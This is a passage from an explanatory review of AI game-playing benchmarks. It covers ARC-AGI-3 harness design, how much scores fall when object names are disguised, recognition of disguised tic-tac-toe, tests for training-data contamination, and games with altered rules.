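Each turn, Aioanei and colleagues' harness shows the model pictures of the current board and of the cells that have changed. The model can also read the board as letters, or as a ready-made list of single-colour patches with their shapes and the patches they touch or enclose. This is more information than a person gets, at least in principle.

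But the model hardly used the list, although its prompt recommended it as the main view of the board. In 100 recorded plays, the model wrote 9,170 different programs, and none of the relations in the list, such as touching or enclosing, appeared in more than 2.1% of them. The model may not have needed the list, or the list may not have suited the games. In LS20, for example, the player has to make one figure match another in shape, colour and orientation. Some parts of the figures touch only at the corners, so a list of single-colour patches splits these figures into pieces.

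Extra description can also hurt performance. When the researchers added a computed summary of the game to every turn, the model completed 43, 42 and 41 levels in three runs, compared with 45 in each of two runs without it. The differences are small, but in a matched comparison the harness cut the conversation 20 times with summaries and 13 times without. The summaries took up room that could have held more of the model's earlier reasoning.

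People and models may also see different moments of a game. The model often plays several moves at once, and the harness then shows it pictures of the board before the first move and after the last. A person who presses one key at a time sees every board in between. In the game VC33, a bar turned orange after the fourth of seven clicks and grey again after the fifth, and the model missed the change.

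The researchers restored the game to that point and let the model continue from there repeatedly. It completed the level in 9 of 20 attempts without help and in 17 of 20 with a message about the orange bar. Similar messages made no difference at three points in other games, where the model succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with or without them. The missing picture mattered in VC33, where the researchers had discovered the problem, but there is no sign yet that it matters widely.

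Misreading the board explains only a minority of this model's failures. Of the 109 failed attempts, 13 came mainly from misreading the board or the output of its own programs, and 38 from a wrong theory of the level. These numbers are rough, because language models sorted the attempts by cause and a second reading of 32 attempts agreed on the main cause in only half of them. A clearer example comes from the third level of LS20, where the model named the new colour-changing tile in all four plays but in three of them walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven recorded people used the tile first.

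Neither *ARC-AGI-3* nor Aioanei and colleagues' paper compares one model's scores on the same games when it is given only pictures and when it is given only text. Any estimate of how much of the gap between people and models comes from format is therefore a guess.

### Identical input or equally readable input

In July, ARC Prize defended its harness by arguing that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that if every company can bring its own harness, a score may reflect the work of the harness's designers. The foundation wants a model to be tested like a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing and no tools.

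OpenAI objected that a generic harness is not neutral. It trains its models to reread their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do this, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they were not built for. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs in September confirmed that the effect is large. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

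Giving players identical input makes even less sense when one of them is a person. Most people would struggle to find the objects in a grid of numbers, so their scores would be a poor measure of how well they learn. A model with weak vision would fail on a picture for the same kind of reason. Equally readable input is a better aim, but it is harder to enforce because making a board easier to read may also give away part of the rules.

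One simple check is whether a person could have written the same description after looking at the board without making a move. A list of patches and the patches they touch mostly passes, though it commits the player to one view of what an object is. "This bar is a timer" fails, because nobody could know that before playing. Restoring a model's own earlier reasoning needs a different justification, namely that everything in it came from the model's play and prior knowledge.

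Tools can give a model an advantage beyond that of format. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. The model built maze solvers and programs that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

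Researchers can measure readability separately by asking each player, before the first move, how many objects are on the board and which ones touch. A player who gets this wrong isn't ready for a test of learning in that format. Researchers could also vary the conditions for human players, which ARC Prize's comparison keeps fixed, by giving a second group of testers pen and paper. This would show how many of people's extra actions come from forgetting.

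## How far scores fall when names are removed, and what the fall means

Giving a model more memory or a more readable board can raise its score by tens of points without telling it any of the rules. To measure the effect of object names, researchers therefore have to change only the names and keep memory, format and instructions fixed. Researchers have made this comparison with board games, planning problems, a potion-making task and computer programs, though Csaba and colleagues did not.

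A full comparison has three conditions. Players see the ordinary names in the named condition and arbitrary labels in the anonymous condition. In the misleading condition they see names that suggest the wrong rules, such as "key" for the creature that kills. Because one set of labels may happen to help or hurt, researchers should repeat the anonymous condition with many sets. Two numbers then summarise the results:

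```
name advantage  =  named score − average anonymous score
label spread    =  highest anonymous score − lowest anonymous score
```

Suppose a model wins 80% of its games with real names and 70%, 62% and 54% with three different sets of labels. Its name advantage is 18 points and its label spread is 16. A researcher who tried only the first set would report an advantage of 10 points, and one who tried only the third would report 26.

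Chance affects the score in each condition. With 100 games per condition and scores near 60%, the difference between two conditions' scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Using the same levels in every condition reduces this error, because hard levels then lower both scores.

### Predicting five moves from written rules

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk compared three label pools in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, the study mentioned earlier. They used 35 games written in the logical language of the General Game Playing competitions, and repeated one of their tests with disguised names. In that test, a model read a game's full rules and a list of five moves, then wrote out the resulting position as a list of facts. A program that runs the rules supplied the correct answer.

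The disguises replaced every symbol that was not part of the language itself:

| Label pool | "cell" becomes | "opponent" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | term12 | term14 |
| Dictionary words | openvessel | calmcompass |
| Random strings | AoinIj6 | Uivv5E |

These are the shares of positions that each model got exactly right, averaged over the games:

| Model | Real names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
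|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points higher with real names than with random strings, 15 higher than with placeholders and 21 higher than with dictionary words. The measured advantage of real names therefore varied by 12 points depending on the replacement labels, which is more than the entire advantage over random strings. If the researchers had tested only random strings, they might have concluded that names hardly matter to this model, even though the effect was more than twice as large with dictionary words.

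The drop in points can also be misleading when models start from different scores. Llama lost 13 points, nearly its whole score, when dictionary words replaced the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more points but kept 71% of its score. Any report of a name advantage should therefore include the scores with and without the original names.

Świechowski and colleagues checked the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It compares two conditions game by game, ranks the differences by size, and shows whether gains or losses dominate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if changing the names had no effect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS, every kind of replacement name lowered scores with a p-value of 0.0005 or less. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the p-value was 0.0005 with dictionary words, 0.0032 with placeholders and 0.11 with random strings.

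They take the last figure as a sign that this model depends less on meaningful names than the others do. That may be right, but a p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the names made no difference, and the best estimate of the fall is still 9 points. None of Llama's differences was significant, because it failed most games even with the real names.

The order of the three pools is less certain than it looks from the averages. All four models scored highest with random strings when answers could earn partial credit, but when only exact answers counted, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS did slightly better with placeholders. The difference between random strings and placeholders was not significant for any model. Three models did significantly worse with dictionary words than with random strings, but two of those p-values were about 0.04, which is weak evidence among 24 tests.

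Each pool also had a single table for all the games, so "cell" was "openvessel" everywhere, and one unfortunate word could lower the score on several related games. This may have happened with three versions of the board game Othello. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 65% and 75% on them with real names, between 45% and 70% with placeholders or random strings, and between 0% and 5% with dictionary words. These three games account for more than 5 of the 6 points between the model's average scores with placeholders and with dictionary words. A second table of dictionary words might have given a quite different result. Testing several tables from each pool would show how much of the spread comes from the kind of label and how much from which labels happened to be drawn.

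### Higher scores without names

In checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the names were removed. It got 65% of positions exactly right with real names, 90% with placeholders and 95% with random strings. The most likely explanation is formatting errors rather than a difference in reasoning. The scoring program gives zero to any answer it can't parse, and even the strongest models sometimes got the brackets or other formatting wrong.

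The partial-credit scores support this explanation. Partial credit is the number of facts that the model's list shares with the correct one, divided by the number of distinct facts across both lists. In a variant called *checkers-mustjump*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 75% of the time with real names, and its average partial credit was also exactly 0.75, so its other answers must have earned nothing. An answer with a wrong move would still have most squares of the board correct, so those answers were probably unreadable. With random strings, the model was exactly right 90% of the time and its average partial credit was 0.996.

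Across all 35 games, the model's partial credit was higher with random strings (0.898) than with real names (0.865). If unreadable answers lowered its score mainly in the named condition, the 9-point advantage with real names understates how much the names helped. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting unreadable answers separately in each condition.

### A gap that grows with each move

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.9 points lower with placeholders than with names after one move, 15.1 points lower after five and 18.1 points lower after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that without familiar words, models have more trouble tracking what each symbol stands for over a long chain of steps. A small, steady drop in accuracy per move would be enough to produce roughly this pattern. If placeholders make the model about 2% less likely to get each further move right, the gap roughly doubles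 by the tenth move.

Errors wouldn't build up in quite this way in an ordinary game, because the harness shows the player the true position after every move. But the player still has to remember what each label did, possibly for hundreds of moves.

These models had written rules to apply and did not need to discover hidden ones. The names therefore could not have supplied a missing rule, and the scores must have fallen for other reasons.

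### Planning problems with disguised names

Planning researchers have used the same control for several years. Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them one at a time. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues released a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" became "attack" and "on top of" became "craves". Ordinary language models scored close to zero on it, and the first reasoning models scored 20% to 30%.

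Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, returned to this puzzle and made 14 more sets of names. They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the same 300 puzzles under each set. It solved 96% with the standard names and between 5% and 47% with the others. The name advantage therefore ranged from 49 to 91 points, a label spread of 42. With 300 puzzles per set, chance accounts for only a few points of that spread.

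The model did worst when the new words were related in meaning. Sets drawn from gardening or legal proceedings were among the hardest, as were pairs of opposites such as "open" and "close". It did better with philosophical terms and with unrelated words. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that a model is less able to override the ordinary meanings of words when those meanings are related.

The researchers also tracked the model's internal activity for each action while it reasoned. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the activity for "attack" became more similar to the activity for the same action under its other names. When they inserted activity from late in successful attempts into the early part of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. So scores probably fell partly because the model had to work out new meanings for familiar words before it could plan with them.

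More recent models lose far less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every action, relation and object name with a random string. These are the tasks solved out of 360:

| Solver | Real names | Random strings | Share of score kept |
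|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program. It processes symbols without using their meanings, so new names can't affect it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, or about 4 percentage points, but it wrote substantially more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Its score would presumably have fallen further under a tighter limit. The advantage from names therefore depends on how much reasoning a model may write, and longer reasoning can show that the disguised tasks were harder for a model even when its score barely falls.

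Corrêa and colleagues report results only for random strings, so they don't show how much scores vary with the choice of labels. Words from a connected subject, such as gardening, might have lowered these models' scores more. The models had all the rules, as they did with the board games.

### A potion task with hidden recipes

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the player has to explore. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and then chooses two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills if the recipe is right and stays empty otherwise. The recipes never change. A potion with two ingredients has 12 possible recipes, and one with four has 24.

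The player first makes each potion twice for practice, then has 144 turns to make whichever potions it likes. It then takes a surprise test in which it has to make every potion without feedback. A model's record holds all its earlier turns.

The researchers wrote a second version with nonsense words. "Potion" became "dax", "ingredient" became "blicket", and basic ingredients such as mushrooms and frogs got names such as "lif" and "toma". The other instructions stayed in plain English, including the explanation that each dax has one correct recipe. Each model played each version 50 times:

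| Model | Free turns, ordinary words | Free turns, nonsense words | Test, ordinary words | Test, nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 64% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 72% | 19% | 22% |
| Centaur | 26% | 37% | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

Each figure is the share of turns on which the model gave a correct recipe. The test columns cover only the six potions the model could have practised. Centaur is a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

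Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that did worse with nonsense words, and its 6-point fall was small compared with the variation between its runs. The other four did slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score doubled, which would be unlikely by chance with 50 runs of each version. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that the words had little effect on the models' behavior.

That is what Bayes' rule predicts for this task. The researchers shuffled the ingredients between recipes, so the word "frog" is no evidence of whether the frog goes in before the mushrooms. Removing the ordinary names therefore took no useful information away from the player.

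A third version used different meaningful words, with acrobatic moves in place of potions and actions such as "tuck" and "jump" in place of ingredients. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the free turns rose from 7% to 45%, a much larger change than nonsense words produced. The new words don't reveal the right sequence either, and Molinaro and colleagues attribute the rise to the model testing possible sequences more systematically. The name advantage could therefore change depending on which ordinary names the named condition uses.

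### Five possible causes of a fall

Researchers who hide the names in a game usually want to know how many rules the names had given away. But scores also fall, sometimes steeply, when a model has every rule in front of it. At least four other things can lower a score, and each calls for its own comparison:

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The names had revealed hidden rules | The name advantage with rules hidden and with rules stated | A larger advantage when the rules are hidden |
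| The names had helped the model recall a known answer | The original task and one with a changed rule or input, both with real names | The old answer to the changed task |
| The labels are too alike | Numbered placeholders and clearly different labels of similar length | Lower scores with placeholders |
| The labels are unfamiliar text | Random strings and real names, with a glossary that explains each string | A gap that remains despite the glossary |
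| The labels have distracting meanings | Unrelated or misleading words and meaningless labels | Lower scores with the words |

The first comparison needs four scores. Suppose a model wins 90% of its games with real names and 60% with arbitrary labels when it has to discover the rules. When the instructions state the rules, it wins 95% and 85%:

```
                real names    arbitrary labels    name advantage
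rules hidden       90%              60%                 30
rules stated       95%              85%                 10
```

Arbitrary labels lower this model's score by 10 points even when it has nothing to discover, so roughly 20 of the 30 points come from what the names revealed about the rules. The subtraction is approximate because scores near 100% have little room to differ. None of the studies described here has all four scores, though Csaba and colleagues could obtain them for their games with their oracle prompt.

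Research on computer code suggests that names can trigger recall. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a program's output before and after renaming its variables and functions, which didn't change what the program did. On 96 solutions to programming-contest problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% with the original names to 68.7% with names made of look-alike characters.

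To test whether the models had memorized published answers, the researchers gave the programs new inputs. GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 of the contest programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names, and 2 with misleading names. The original names had evidently been helping it retrieve answers it had seen before.

Look-alike names lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the original inputs from 99.3% to 91.8%. The model never gave an old output for these programs, so recall of old outputs doesn't explain the fall. A small fall doesn't rule out recall, because a model can recognise a task even after every name has been removed, as QwQ-32B did with one version of Mystery Blocksworld.

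**Similar or unfamiliar labels.** Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models confuse placeholders such as term12 and term13, while random strings are easier to tell apart. Their own comparison gives this idea little support, because the difference between the two kinds of label was not significant. Le and colleagues' results fit it better, since look-alike names lowered all four models' scores on the contest programs more than any of the other three kinds of new name did. But look-alike names are also unlike anything in normal code, so the scores may have fallen because the text was unfamiliar.

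In *Lomekwi*'s game of locked doors, models did best with single letters and failed completely with random strings, whereas in the board-game study by Świechowski and colleagues, models did about as well with random strings as with placeholders. These results don't contradict each other, because the board-game study did not test single letters, *Lomekwi* did not test numbered placeholders, and only the locked-door game requires a player to keep track of labels over many turns. Researchers should therefore test a set of labels in the game where they intend to use it.

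**Distracting meanings.** Mystery Blocksworld is the clearest case of labels' meanings distracting models, since every set of words disguised the same puzzles and the sets of connected words lowered scores the most. Dictionary words also lowered scores the most in the board games. People have similar trouble, as when Dubey and colleagues drew deadly spikes as ice cream. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares how people and models read disguised code. It treats confident misreading of misleading names as a human failure and tests whether models share it.

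But misleading names don't always lower scores much. Le and colleagues gave functions names that described the wrong operation, such as "compute_max" for one that adds numbers. GPT-4o still scored 82.3% on the contest programs, almost the same as with the original names. Perhaps a model can check a short program line by line and ignore what its functions are called. In a game with hidden rules, the player has no code to check and can correct a false impression only by playing.

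Dictionary words such as "openvessel" also test distraction only mildly, because they are unrelated to the game and do not suggest a specific wrong rule. A truly misleading condition would swap names within a game, calling the rook "bishop" and the bishop "rook", but none of the board-game disguises did this.

### When the score does not fall

A model can score the same with and without names and still not have learned the game. The names may have carried no information, as in the potion task, or the model may be failing in both conditions. Llama's board game scores were already so low that they could hardly fall further, and no disguise changed them by a statistically significant amount.

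High scores can be equally uninformative. GPT-5 made a correct potion on 87% of its free turns with ordinary words and on 95% with nonsense words, but these scores don't show that it learned the game quickly without help from names. It typically found one recipe and kept using it. With ordinary words, it chose the same potion as on the turn before on 93% of turns. Its median test score was about 17%, which is what a player who knows one of the six recipes should score.

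Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept its score, but its result is good evidence of learning. It gave the right recipe on 98% of test turns with nonsense words, across all six potions. The recipes were arbitrary, so it could not have known them beforehand or inferred them from the words. It could have found them only by trying combinations and using the results in its record.

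## Recognising a game from its rules and layout

Renaming objects doesn't change how they behave. In the key-and-door game, ORANGE disappears when the avatar reaches it and appears in the inventory. GREEN blocks the avatar until it has ORANGE, then lets it win. Most people who have played a few video games would think of GREEN as a door because of this behaviour.

Random labels can't prevent a player from recognising a game by its rules and layout. In terms of Bayes' rule, they make the label equally probable under every theory T of the game's rules, but they don't change P(T), the probability the player gave that theory beforehand. Suppose GREEN has just blocked the avatar. An experienced player might give a 50% probability to the theory that GREEN will open once the avatar has collected something. If that theory is correct, this player has 1 bit left to learn on this point, while a player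 who gives it 1% has about 6.6 bits left, even though neither has read a meaningful name.

The layout also gives clues to which objects are walls and which game is being played. For example, a stream of identical squares that leaves one spot and moves steadily into a pit looks like the 1991 puzzle game *Lemmings*.

### Tic-tac-toe in four disguises

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested whether models play tic-tac-toe equally well when its description changes. They wrote four disguised versions, all with the same underlying structure as the original:

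- B and W: these letters replace X and O, and the instructions don't name the game.
- Sum to 15: players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins.
- Sum to 30: the same game with 5 added to every number, so the numbers run from 6 to 14.
- River: two players try to cross a river of width 15 in three jumps. They take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and only one player can have each length.

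The number games are tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into magic squares:

```
SUM TO 15       SUM TO 30
2  7  6          7  12  11
9  5  1         14  10   6
4  3  8          9   8  13
```

Every row, column and diagonal on the left adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Claiming the 5 is therefore the same move as taking the centre square.

Nine models each played 100 games of every version against a program that never makes a mistake. Rada and Lisý measured the share of moves that a perfect player could have made, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good. They also searched summaries of the models' reasoning, about 400 for each model and disguise, for the name of the original game. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of optimal moves and the second is the percentage of traces that named tic-tac-toe:

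| Model | Ordinary game | B and W | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88 | 87 / 83 | 89 / 93 | 79 / 42 | 84 / 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96 | 95 / 100 | 99 / 92 | 99 / 26 | 70 / 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90 | 89 / 94 | 90 / 95 | 78 / 54 | 84 / 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 92 / 36 | 97 / 59 | 97 / 58 | 95 / 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 83 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 76 |
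| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 63 | 72 / 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 97 / 49 | 100 / 58 | 100 / 44 | 99 / 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 83 | 100 / 98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96 | 98 / 42 | 100 / 91 | 94 / 28 | 96 / 76 |

Most models played the disguised versions about as well as the ordinary game. The main exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, which fell to 70% and 72% in the river story, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS, which lost roughly 10 and 12 points when the numbers had to add up to 30. Models did best when the target was 15, probably because the magic square is a well-known puzzle.

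Recognition varied much more. On average, 78% of traces named tic-tac-toe when only the markers had changed, and 86% did when the target was 15. Adding 5 to every number cut the average to 49%. The average for the river story was 66%, and most models named the game more often there than with the shifted numbers.

Every model also wrote more per move in the river story than in the ordinary game, from about 1.5 times as much for GPT-OSS to 4.4 times as much for GPT-5.4. The disguises made the game more work even for models that played just as well.

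### What steady play rules out

Rada and Lisý treat the trace counts as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a game without writing its name. Their figures suggest that this happened often. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in 49% of traces when it played with B and W on a three-by-three board, but in 71% when the game was presented as jumping across a river. The board can hardly have been harder to recognise, so the model probably had no reason to name the game there, but some reason to name it when translating jump lengths into squares. The researchers also had only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit a name that the full text contains.

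The models' steady play means they can't have relied only on memorised boards of Xs and Os, because the number games have no such boards to match. But a model could still work out that the numbers form a magic square, place the position on an imaginary board and play from memory.

Rada and Lisý argue that good play doesn't depend on recognition. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only 26% of traces when the target was 30, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. With so few mistakes overall, its moves must have been nearly perfect even in traces that didn't name the game. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need to write the name. It is less clear whether it needs to recognise the game, because it may do so without naming it. In the river story, the two models that named the game least often were also those whose play worsened most. Recognition may have helped the others, or these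 two may have found the story confusing.

Nim, a game in which players take stones from piles, was harder to disguise. Rada and Lisý replaced the piles with light bulbs that players dim, and in another version had players add stones until each pile reached a target. Even in the version with added stones, each model named Nim in 71% to 99% of its traces.

All these models had the complete rules from the start. A player who has to discover the rules one collision at a time would presumably recognise the game later.

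### Unfamiliar games mistaken for familiar ones

Players can also mistake an unfamiliar game for one they know. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines 160 replays of the two models on ARC-AGI-3's games, where both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

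The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar rules for those of known games, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Breakout (in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to break bricks) and Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse). GPT-5.5 mistook LS20, where the player has to make one figure match another, for Breakout. In CD82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern, but GPT-5.5 looked for the physics of falling sand or the rules of Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour. The models then used up moves testing things that those games would allow.

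Models sometimes kept guessing at familiar games after making a correct observation. In AR25, pieces move as mirror images of each other. GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, and never settled on reflection as the rule.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 won the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported the active character. The mistake did not matter on that level, so a researcher who saw only this win would have concluded that the model understood the game. The second level required the model to push things and match shapes, but it kept building on its theory about clicks and never recovered.

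ARC Prize concludes that these analogies "hijacked action selection". The examples fit that description, but the analysis gives no count of the moves or losses the analogies caused. A different failure was the most common: a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a general rule. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs because the standard test didn't return it. Those runs were set up to make the model explain how it interpreted the game, which may have invited comparisons with games it knew.

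A familiar idea can also be the right one. When GPT-6 Astra played TU93, a maze with guards and patrols, in a harness that let it run code, it started with a maze-solving program. According to ARC Prize, it then added programs for combat and patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the board. Such a check can expose a bad analogy before the model wastes many moves on it.

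Anonymised labels don't give every player the same neutral starting point. If a model's score rises when the names are restored, the model may have learned the rules directly from them, or the names may have kept it from mistaking the game for a different one.

### Public games and training data

A model may have read about a test game and about similar games. Schaul's 2013 paper printed a key-and-door game, and the GVGAI collection has been public for years. The rules and level maps of the games in *Reason to Play* are in an open code repository. Several of these games also imitate older ones. *Zelda* and *Lemmings* take their names and main ideas from commercial games, *Plaque Attack* follows an Atari game, and *Bait* resembles Sokoban.

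A game's resemblance to a famous one is evidently not enough for a model to win it. Most of the models did well on *Zelda* but badly on *Lemmings*, although both are based on well-known games.

Exposure could give a model general or specific knowledge of a game. The model might know only that games with keys usually have doors. It might remember the rule file, and so know that on some later levels of *Zelda*, elves carry the keys and doors and run away from the avatar. It might even remember a level's map. Colour labels don't hide the map, because the harness still gives every object's position. A model that remembered where the key starts could identify it by its coordinates before making a move.

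DeepSeek V3.2 showed no sign of recognising the game on its first level of *Zelda*. It had to work out which object it controlled, and it planned to visit the door before the key. This is some evidence against memorisation, but only for one model on one level.

Several findings would point to memorisation:

- Given the first lines of a public rule file or level map, the model writes out the rest accurately, and it can't do this for a new file in the same style.
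- Before its first move, the model identifies the objects more accurately on public levels than on new levels of the same kind.
- The model mentions a rule that it hasn't met yet. On later levels of *Bait*, the avatar has to push metal into a mould to make the key. A model that mentioned the mould on level one would almost certainly know the game.
- After a researcher changes one rule, the model keeps acting on the published rule even though nothing in its own play supports it.
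- The model does much worse when a researcher mirrors the map, a change that leaves the level exactly as difficult.

The comparison with new levels matters in the second test because a player can often guess an object's role from its position. Suppose a level has three objects, each with a different one of three roles. A player who guesses at random gets all three right on one level in six, and on ten levels in a row about once in 60 million tries. But designers tend to put doors far from the avatar, and a player who knows this will do better than chance without having seen any of the levels. Repeating one level with new labels doesn't solve the problem, because a guess based on position will be right every time or wrong every time.

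The third test needs no new experiments for the games in *Reason to Play*, because anyone could search the study's released traces for rules that appear too early.

Poor play in unusual positions is a weaker sign. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 games against a perfect opponent but only 68 against one that sometimes made mistakes. It also made 23 illegal or unreadable moves against the weaker opponent and 8 against the perfect one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent led the game into positions that are rare in training data. No other model had such a large gap, so this may be specific to GPT-OSS.

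None of these tests can prove that a model has never seen a game, because a model may have learned from a file that it can't recite. *SciGame* (2026), a test in which models try to discover scientific laws, adds recently published relationships to reduce contamination. But it relies on the training cutoff dates that companies report, and it acknowledges that this approach can't rule contamination out.

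### New games

A model can't have memorised a game that nobody has published. ARC Prize makes this argument for ARC-AGI-3, which includes some hidden games. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) likewise designed 20 kinds of text game by hand, each with hidden rules that they say no existing game has. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same, so a player can't succeed by repeating an earlier sequence of moves.

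Li and colleagues also tested models without giving them records of earlier episodes. In this condition, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 on a normalised scale, and its scores fell by 5.1 points between the early and late episodes. When the prompt included those records, it averaged 48.2 and its scores rose by 11.4 points. The rise is good evidence of learning across episodes, because a memorised game would give the model an advantage from the start, with or without the records. Even without them, the model got a substantial score in games that were new to it, from some mixture of general knowledge, learning within an episode, and luck.

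The top human result peaked at 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But the model's average over all episodes was higher, at 61.0 compared with 53.5. Li and colleagues chose the human results by their peak scores, so the comparison is weak evidence of how typical players perform.

The main drawback of new games is the work of making and testing them. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. If its 486 testers had attended one session each, the basic payments would have come to about $56,000. Games also stop being new once researchers publish them, and keeping them secret makes it harder for others to check whether the rules are fair. The analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also shows that a model can associate even an entirely new game with an old one.

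### Rules that contradict common sense

Researchers can also alter an existing game so that prior knowledge is wrong. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. In the altered versions, mining stone might yield diamonds, cows might attack, and lava might be safe to walk on.

Many combinations of shuffled rules make the game impossible to play. If mining wood takes a wooden pickaxe and making the pickaxe takes wood, the player can never get either. The researchers' program therefore checked that every goal was achievable and that the world held enough of each material. They also required a way to regain anything the player could lose, so if cows now cause injury, something else has to restore health. They kept each tool's usual raw materials because they assumed the player would infer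 them from a name like "wooden pickaxe".

GPT-4, prompted to write out its reasoning between actions, scored 8.0% in the ordinary world, 4.6% in a world with new rules for gathering and making things, and 1.0% in a world that also had new rules for terrain and survival. These scores combine the success rates for 22 goals and give extra weight to progress on hard ones.

GPT-4's mistaken expectations don't explain all of that fall. DreamerV3, a deep reinforcement learning program trained from scratch in each world for a million steps, scored 14.2% in the ordinary game but only 4.0% in the world with all three kinds of change, so that world must have been harder in itself. Another altered world, with new rules for survival and for gathering and making things, gives a cleaner comparison. DreamerV3 scored 15.9% there, about as well as in the ordinary game, while GPT-4 fell to 1.3%.

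Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the rules of this world and of the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary world | Altered world | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules hidden | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.7 points |
| Rules stated | 11.6% | 9.2% | 2.4 points |

The same kind of four-way comparison would separate the effects of names. Stating the rules removed about two thirds of the difference, so GPT-4's main problem was failing to discover them. It also seems to have had some trouble acting on rules that contradict common sense, since a difference of 2.4 points remained. But its record held only the last ten steps or 3,896 tokens, so it may have found some rules and then lost them.

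*Mars*'s results with GPT-4, now an old model, provide little evidence of what current models can do. Its method is still in use. *Learn2Play Bench* includes rules that go against common sense, and *SciGame* pairs real scientific relationships with altered ones, so researchers can see whether a model relies on the evidence or on its prior knowledge.

Reversed rules have the same drawback as misleading names, because a low score may only mean that the player was slow to give up a false belief. They can also make a game easier by accident. In one *Mars* world, the player could dig up diamonds by hand, and a version of GPT-4 with a memory for successful plans collected diamonds more often there than in the ordinary game.

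### Rules that change during play

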